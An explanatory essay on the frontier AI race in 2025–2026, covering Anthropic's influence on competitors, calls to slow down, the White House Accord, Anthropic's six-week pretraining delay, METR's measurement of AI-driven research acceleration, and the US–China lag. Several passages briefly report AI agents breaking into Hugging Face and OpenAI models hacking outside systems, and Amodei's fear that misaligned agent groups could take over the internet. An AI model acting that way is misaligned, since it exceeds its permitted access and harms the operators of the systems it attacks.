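Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that when Anthropic races to superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top, it draws other companies into both races. He thinks this is a bad bargain because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards far too low. A careful company can also make building AI look more acceptable. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, quotes the commentator Liron Shapira as saying that Anthropic's work "makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Amodei thinks a leading company has more power to raise standards, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

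The release of ChatGPT is good evidence for the critics, because Anthropic caused a rival to speed up even though it held its own model back. Anthropic had trained its first Claude model by the summer of 2022, but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had heard Anthropic was developing a chatbot and hurried to release their own. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4.

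The effect was probably a matter of months, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 when it released ChatGPT and would soon have released GPT-4 publicly anyway.

GPT-3 may have done more to start the race. It had 175 billion weights, whereas Google's largest comparable model of 2019 had 11 billion. By December 2020, about seven months after OpenAI described GPT-3, DeepMind had trained a larger model than GPT-3, called Gopher, though it did not announce it for another year. The race would have come anyway if DeepMind was already working toward models that large, but if it was copying OpenAI, nobody knows how long it would otherwise have waited.

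Defenders of the careful companies can also point to competitors that never claimed to act for safety's sake. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, an early 2025 interview with Schneider, Amodei listed the companies able to train the largest models as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and perhaps Meta and xAI, with China's DeepSeek as a possible addition. The hedge fund behind DeepSeek had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before ChatGPT existed, so it might well have entered the field anyway. But people who said they feared what others would build started three of those six companies, and Google owns DeepMind. Meta and DeepSeek built their large language models only after OpenAI had shown with GPT-3 what such models could do.

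So the race would probably have happened without these founders, but later and with fewer companies. Their joining could still be worth it if their companies were much safer than the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the existing developers have a 30% chance of losing control of superintelligence, and that a new company with a 10% chance joins them and is 30% likely to finish first. If the extra competition doesn't change anyone's risk, the overall risk falls from 30% to 24%. If it raises everyone's risk by more than six percentage points, the overall risk is higher than it was before the company joined.

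The founders also have to be right that their company will be more careful than its rivals. If it isn't, it only adds competition. Musk helped start OpenAI as a careful alternative to Google, and less than eight years later he started xAI as a careful alternative to OpenAI.

### Did they change how others behave?

Amodei describes one way good practices spread. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but suspects some candidates mention safety because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead the other companies about what recruits want.

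The spread of safety frameworks fits Amodei's account. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish their own. But Anthropic was not the only cause. The evaluator METR had helped develop the idea, and the British government had asked companies for such policies before its 2023 summit at Bletchley Park.

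The frameworks were also often vague, as Karnofsky (2024) admitted in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He compared them to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and then improves, and suggested judging companies by how often they revised their frameworks and whether they settled the open questions. The companies did revise them, but not always for the better. OpenAI and Anthropic both later made some of their promises depend on what rivals do, so weaker standards can spread in the same way as stronger ones.

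### Calls to slow down

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. The group became known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress ends in disaster. Its new plan depends on a slowdown that the United States and China could each verify. According to Axios' *First look*, several companies in several countries would advance slowly and publish almost everything except their models' weights, so that outsiders could check their work.

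In *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, Albergotti found that the plan still allowed for unprecedented economic growth, because the world has barely begun to use the AI it already has. He also thought it read a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo told Axios that the right policy was worth recommending even to an audience that would probably not listen.

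The same month, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter that asked for less. Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, in case the world needed them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the letter.

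On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the dangers but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no one else would act responsibly (Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives* quotes the post at length). The reasoning he describes is close to the strategy Amodei says Anthropic does not follow.

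Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he expected the pressure to make people cut corners later. His account is therefore better evidence of how Anthropic's staff think than of any particular lapse. He gave up money to speak out, since he left before his shares vested.

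Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science research at Anthropic, replied that his former colleague Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow down, though not to halt training. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned group of them might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could be able to take over the entire internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models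 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its own employees have, and Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what others did. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

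Altman agreed within an hour and said that OpenAI would let in evaluators too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little to slow an intelligence explosion, because companies could still use their unreleased models to build better ones.

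In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition was dangerous, but pointed out that Amodei's own company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He doubted that the industry should regulate itself. A leader has a selfish reason to want everyone to slow down, since that would preserve its lead, but this doesn't explain why Altman, who was behind, agreed so quickly.

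The American and Chinese governments were less receptive. On 13 September, a reporter asked President Trump about slowing down, and he answered that America was ahead of China and should stay there. The next day Vice President Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a Trojan horse (Common Dreams (2026), citing the Associated Press). China's state-run Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

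Amodei had made that accusation easy to make. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted to stop China from getting advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to slow down only in ways that would not let China overtake the United States. China would have little reason to join a slowdown that kept it in second place.

### The White House Accord

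On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes much of the text. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the process. The signatories also accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law.

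The promises are voluntary. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord contains no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply.

None of these controls limits how fast a company may develop AI. Trump said at the signing that there would be a winner and a loser, and probably no second place. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. Better auditing could still help verify a later slowdown.

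The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If those warnings were about isolating agents during tests, they would strengthen the case that haste contributed to the Hugging Face break-in. Their dismissal would also show that an internal safety team, which the accord requires, achieves little when executives can ignore it.

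### Six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He said that Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. He called six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

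Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. It will not use a new frontier model for research on making AI more capable until 14 days after training it. Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) adds that the company had suspended the general release of new frontier models and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

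Outsiders cannot easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company alone will decide when its preparations are good enough. The blog also found that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors on 26 October. The earlier disclosure makes the announcement look more like publicity, but it also makes the delay more believable, because a false statement in a share prospectus can bring legal trouble.

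The AI Futures Project used its model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The delay the group considered stops one pretraining run while the rest of the company's research and development continues, so researchers can keep improving their methods with the previous model's help.

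Postponing a model by six weeks can set research back by only a few days. Suppose the postponed model would have made research 6% faster than the model it replaces. If researchers get it six weeks late, they lose 6% of 42 days' work, or about two and a half days. The loss would be much larger if each new model sped up research much more, or if Anthropic had also stopped its research.

The waiting period would matter more if Anthropic kept it in place, because it applies to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's latest model to estimate how much it would delay superintelligence. Lifland estimated the delay to two earlier milestones.

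| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

These are medians from one group's model, and Lifland stresses how uncertain his figures are. They also depend on developers applying the wait throughout the period of rapid progress, which Anthropic has not promised to do. Even so, the 60-day wait would add about four months, far less than the year or two that Amodei wanted in September.

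The time left to slow the race is also getting shorter. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward in response, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now all think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

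### What one company can do alone

Anthropic's restraint might achieve more than a delay of two or three days. Better protection for model weights would make it harder for a rival government to steal the company's lead, and that benefit would last after January. Six weeks of the company's safety research might also be worth more shortly before a dangerous training run than at another time.

A reader who commented on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) explained why Anthropic might delay but not stop. Suppose the company thinks superintelligence has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, and 60% if a rival does. Stopping for good would leave the work to developers it trusts less. But a short delay that lowered Anthropic's chance of finishing first from 40% to 35% would still be worthwhile if it made Anthropic's own AI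 about three percentage points more likely to go well. The models of unilateral pauses lead to a similar conclusion, since restraint is easier to justify when it gives up little of the lead.

The delay seems to have cost Anthropic little money so far. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Part of the rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason. Anthropic had also released new models three weeks earlier, so it still had new products to sell. But investors did not punish the company for waiting, which weakens the claim that competition makes any restraint impossible.

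Rivals have copied some of what Anthropic did, but not the delay. The clearest case is OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators, which Altman made in direct reply to Amodei. But Mowshowitz reports that neither company is giving evaluators the full access an employee has, since both have trade secrets to protect. No rival is known to have postponed a training run in the days since Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI had paused some of its work in August, but that was in response to the Hugging Face break-in.

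OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has instead proposed that all developers agree not to train models below a certain perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until they can understand and monitor AI better. His proposal, like the July letter, is a promise to slow down together. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help but that other methods would work better, partly because a company could deliberately train a very capable model that scores badly on perplexity.

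American companies may not be able to make such an agreement by themselves, because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors to limit what they produce. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's support, but the government wants to win the race.

If it did agree, the United States might be able to slow down for a while without losing its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. When American developers hold back a new model, Chinese developers have less to copy, so the gap may hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the lead, but probably not eliminate it.

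That would give American companies months to work on safety. Lifland thinks they need many years, more than any lead over China would provide. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

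## What can be measured to tell the views apart

Lifland's advice to pause and Aschenbrenner's advice to get far ahead both depend on guesses about the world, some of which can be checked. People can at least partly measure how fast AI progress is speeding up, how long a lead lasts, how rivals react when someone slows down, and how dangerous superintelligence seems to those who would have to agree to stop.

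### The speed of progress

A sharp acceleration in AI progress would make a short lead more valuable but the winner's system harder to control, so it would not settle the argument between Aschenbrenner and his critics Katzke and Futerman. It would, however, count against those who expect AI to be an ordinary technology and the race to have no winner.

The best evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains the part of their findings that Anthropic let them publish. They interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. On their main measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had risen 1.9 times as fast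 since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR settled on a doubling but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

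METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, and thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check its guess that AI now accounts for about 80% of the speedup, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said, reasonably, that publishing the causes could show others how to go faster. His statement is reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR has shown some independence, since it also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

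*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers about ten times. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Progress comes from better software and more training compute, and only the software has sped up. If the two used to contribute equally, software must now improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate from nine times to about ten.

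In informal polls, Anthropic's employees similarly said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A good reason to doubt such self-reports is a METR trial from early 2025, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them faster. In a later trial, METR (2026) estimated that programmers from the original group took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The later trial probably missed some of the programmers and tasks that AI helps most.

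Anthropic's progress could also have jumped once without continuing to accelerate. *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, by the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, mentions this possibility, and also that companies may be training for the tests or may have shifted computing power towards reinforcement learning. The acceleration that came with reasoning models is a precedent. Epoch AI found it in three measures of capability but not in a fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers had not focused their recent training on tasks of that kind.

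A one-time jump would leave Anthropic's pace at about twice the old rate, whereas a feedback loop would keep raising it. Another year of scores should help tell the two apart, although some benchmarks in the index are already close to their maximum scores.

### Is each step getting harder?

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely, as Noahpinion explains. The cost of training the most advanced language models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch figures in the Hindustan Times article *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*.

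METR's result is compatible with theirs, because a company can advance twice as fast even if each step takes much more effort. Cotra's estimate supports them in one respect, since if researchers who work ten times as fast only double the pace of progress, returns are diminishing steeply.

Whether AI research can keep speeding itself up depends on a number usually called r. Suppose that each time the total amount of research doubles, AI software becomes 2^r times as efficient. Once AI does all the research, more efficient software also means more research, since the same chips can run more AI researchers. If r is 1.25, each doubling of efficiency takes about 13% less time than the one before, so progress accelerates even though ideas are getting harder to find. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 19% longer, so progress slows. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence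 Explosion?* (2025) argued that the evidence allowed for an explosion.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He relies on OpenAI's records of how its models handle real research tasks. The models succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, the longest tasks they could complete 80% of the time took a person about 15 minutes. But on METR's coding benchmark, Naam expects OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to manage tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long. He also notes that, according to Anthropic's figures, AI helps with or leads more than 90% of the company's research tasks but completes none on its own.

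Naam's claim that progress had not yet accelerated, made in September before METR's study, now looks wrong. His point about autonomy has held up better. METR also found that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it would soon do more alone. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, expects AI to move quickly beyond assisting people. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics because a computer can check the results in both fields, and in mathematics AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems in about three years.

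Some forecasts are specific enough to be tested soon. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to doing all of it by the end of the year. If OpenAI's models still need help with half-hour tasks by then, Naam will have been right about the obstacle.

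The most useful missing figure is progress per dollar, including what companies spend on running AI researchers. If that figure rose as AI took over the work, Garicano and Imas's argument would be much weaker. METR had access to Anthropic's spending on AI agents, so a later study could calculate it.

### How large leads are, and how long they last

Advocates of racing expect that the United States can gain a long lead and keep it. Critics expect rivals to copy advances or discover them independently. The usual test is the number of months between the first American model to reach a given score and the first Chinese model to do so.

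ChinaTalk's estimate of six or seven months is close to the average since 2023, which Epoch AI put at seven months in January 2026, with a range of four to 14. The gap has therefore neither widened nor narrowed steadily. In October 2025, Epoch estimated that models whose weights anyone can download lagged by an average of about three months. It is odd that this lag is so much shorter, since many of the best of these models are Chinese. Meta's open models explain part of the difference, but the estimates also depend on the period and method researchers choose.

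At Anthropic's doubled pace, a seven-month lead equals 14 months of progress at the old rate. Even if AI sped up military research tenfold, the lead would equal less than six years of ordinary progress, far short of the coalition's lead over Iraq.

A lag measured in months can stay the same while the gap in capability grows. If American developers had doubled their pace in October 2025 while Chinese developers kept theirs, the lag would stay at seven months for the first seven months, because Chinese developers would still be reaching levels that the Americans had reached before they sped up. By December 2026, after 14 months, the lag would be ten and a half months. If it were still six or seven months by then, that would suggest that Chinese developers had sped up too, perhaps by learning from American models.

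Unreleased models complicate this comparison. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the acceleration METR measured involved three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. If American companies keep their best models private for longer, the gap between public models can stay the same while the actual gap widens. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but no outside evaluator is known to have studied them as METR studied Anthropic's.

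In a better comparison, the same evaluator would test both countries' leading internal models on new problems that neither side had trained on. The comparison would also have to include how many copies of its model each side could run, since a country with more chips gets more work out of an equally good model.

### What chip export controls have done

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. To some extent, the rules both held Chinese developers back, as supporters expected, and pushed China into making its own chips, as critics expected.

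The controls seem to hurt Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Yet the gap between American and Chinese models has not clearly widened. The controls may have kept the gap from closing, or Chinese developers may have made up for having fewer chips by using them better and learning from American models.

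China was developing substitutes before the AI controls existed. It started a large national fund for its chip industry in 2014, and in July 2022 analysts found an advanced chip made by the Chinese company SMIC in a cryptocurrency-mining machine. The best-known sign of the effort came in August 2023, when Huawei released a phone with a similar SMIC processor. The controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from domestic suppliers.

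DeepSeek trained its V3 model cheaply in 2024, but this is weak evidence for either side. It used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the first set of export rules. Its success therefore shows how much it could do with chips the rules had failed to stop. American companies were also finding ways to train models more cheaply, even though no shortage forced them to.

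Relaxing the controls would be a better test than tightening them, because new chips can affect training within months, while new factories take years. If Chinese companies bought large numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips and their models then caught up, a shortage of chips had probably been holding them back. But the Chinese government might discourage this to protect its own industry, as it did with Nvidia's weaker H20 in 2025. In that case, low sales would show that the government valued independence more than immediate computing power.

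### How rivals respond to a slowdown

When one developer slows down, advocates of racing expect the others to carry on or speed up to take its place, while advocates of restraint expect at least some of the others to slow down too if those developers believe the slowdown is real. Outsiders can watch release dates, purchases of computing power and safety commitments, but each can be misleading.

Release dates are public and exact, but they reflect decisions companies made months earlier. If OpenAI's next release came two weeks earlier or later than expected, nobody could tell whether Anthropic's delay had made any difference. A company can also train on schedule and postpone only the release, or postpone training and still release on schedule.

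Companies order chips and plan data centers well in advance, so if a company buys more soon after a rival pauses, it is probably following an older plan. If it buys less, falling share prices may be the cause. Anthropic announced its delay soon after a sharp fall in AI shares, so if rivals spend less next year, they may be responding to investors rather than to the delay.

People can easily get the order of events wrong, as one example of a supposed response shows. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. Critics at the American Enterprise Institute pointed to Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who had announced a plan to build superintelligence and more than $53 billion in investment, according to Roussel and colleagues, who place his announcement shortly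 after the statement. But Alibaba had announced the spending in February and Wu had presented the plan in September, so neither was a reaction to the statement.

Safety commitments are the quickest measure to change, but they are also the easiest for companies to make. Anthropic finished training another model in the month Amodei called for a slowdown or the month after. That did not break any promise, since he had asked the companies to slow down together, but it shows why a promise to slow down is weak evidence of an actual slowdown.

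The comparison is harder still because companies may be reacting to the same event. If OpenAI and Anthropic both tighten security, each may be responding to the Hugging Face break-in rather than to the other. Companies also choose when to pause, and Anthropic paused when it had new products to sell. Rivals might react differently to a company that paused when it was behind.

Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research could provide better evidence, because it happens with every model. Evaluators inside several companies could record planned and actual training dates before and after each wait. The case for racing would be much stronger if rivals that knew about the wait repeatedly started training runs earlier than planned, and weaker if they adopted similar waits without an accident or a new law prompting them.

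### How dangerous people think it is

In the game models, restraint depends on how likely and how bad governments think a catastrophe would be. In the largest survey of experts, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or journals. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Most still thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and the researchers disagreed about whether slower progress would be better.

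In the model from LessWrong, the 15% risk that Roussel and colleagues use can justify mutual restraint if a disaster is about six times as bad as winning is good. At a 5% risk, a disaster would have to be 19 times as bad.

The answers also depended heavily on wording. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date for every task was 2060. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and they answered before reasoning models existed, so the results are a poor guide to what researchers believe now. Rendall and colleagues note that forecasts of AGI's arrival have quickly moved earlier since then.

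More than half of those who answered the survey's question about acceleration saw at least an even chance that technology would be advancing more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. That is closer to Aschenbrenner's view than to Naam's, but publishing papers on AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects on the rest of technology.

Polls show widespread public concern. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and polling in which about 60% supported a six-month pause. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute poll, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. These polls asked different questions, so they cannot show whether concern is rising. The institute campaigns for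 a ban, but Roussel and colleagues say a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported its result.

None of those questions makes people choose between an American pause and a Chinese lead, which is the choice in the game models. Someone can want developers to wait and still want America to go ahead if China won't wait. Pollsters in both countries could ask each respondent about both a joint pause and a unilateral one, and repeat the questions every year.

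Even that would not measure the beliefs of the few leaders who decide whether a country races. They may worry less than voters do, or may worry in private while sounding confident in public. What they are willing to give up for caution would reveal more about their beliefs than their speeches. For example, a government that let inspectors into its largest data centers would be giving up military and commercial advantages to reduce the risk.

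The table below gives observations that could come within the next few years. "Restraint" covers holding back alone as well as by agreement.

| Observation | Which view it would favour |
|---|---|
| AI takes over most research and progress keeps accelerating | Neither, because a decisive lead and loss of control both become more likely |
| Progress stops accelerating although AI does most of the research | Restraint, because a lead would buy less military power. The hope of earlier economic benefits would remain |
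| China's lag grows well beyond a year, with internal models included | Racing, because a long lead would be possible |
| China's lag stays near seven months while American progress remains twice as fast as before | Restraint, because rivals would be sharing the gains from American speed |
| China makes many more of its own AI chips | Neither, because it was building up its chip industry before the controls |
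| Chinese models catch up soon after the United States relaxes its chip controls | Racing, if the United States restores the controls, because it could then hold China back |
| A rival releases a model on schedule after another developer pauses | Neither, because it probably chose the date before the pause |
| Rivals repeatedly bring training forward when another developer waits | Racing, and restraint only under an agreement that each side can check |
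| Rivals postpone training without an accident or a new law | Restraint, because one developer's caution would be spreading |
| More companies sign voluntary safety promises | Neither, unless their training schedules or spending change |
| Spies or inspectors find a large secret project in China | Racing, because China would be competing in earnest |
| More voters say they fear superintelligence | Neither, unless it changes what leaders do |
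| Washington and Beijing both accept inspections of their largest data centers | Restraint, because each would be paying a real cost to make an agreement work |
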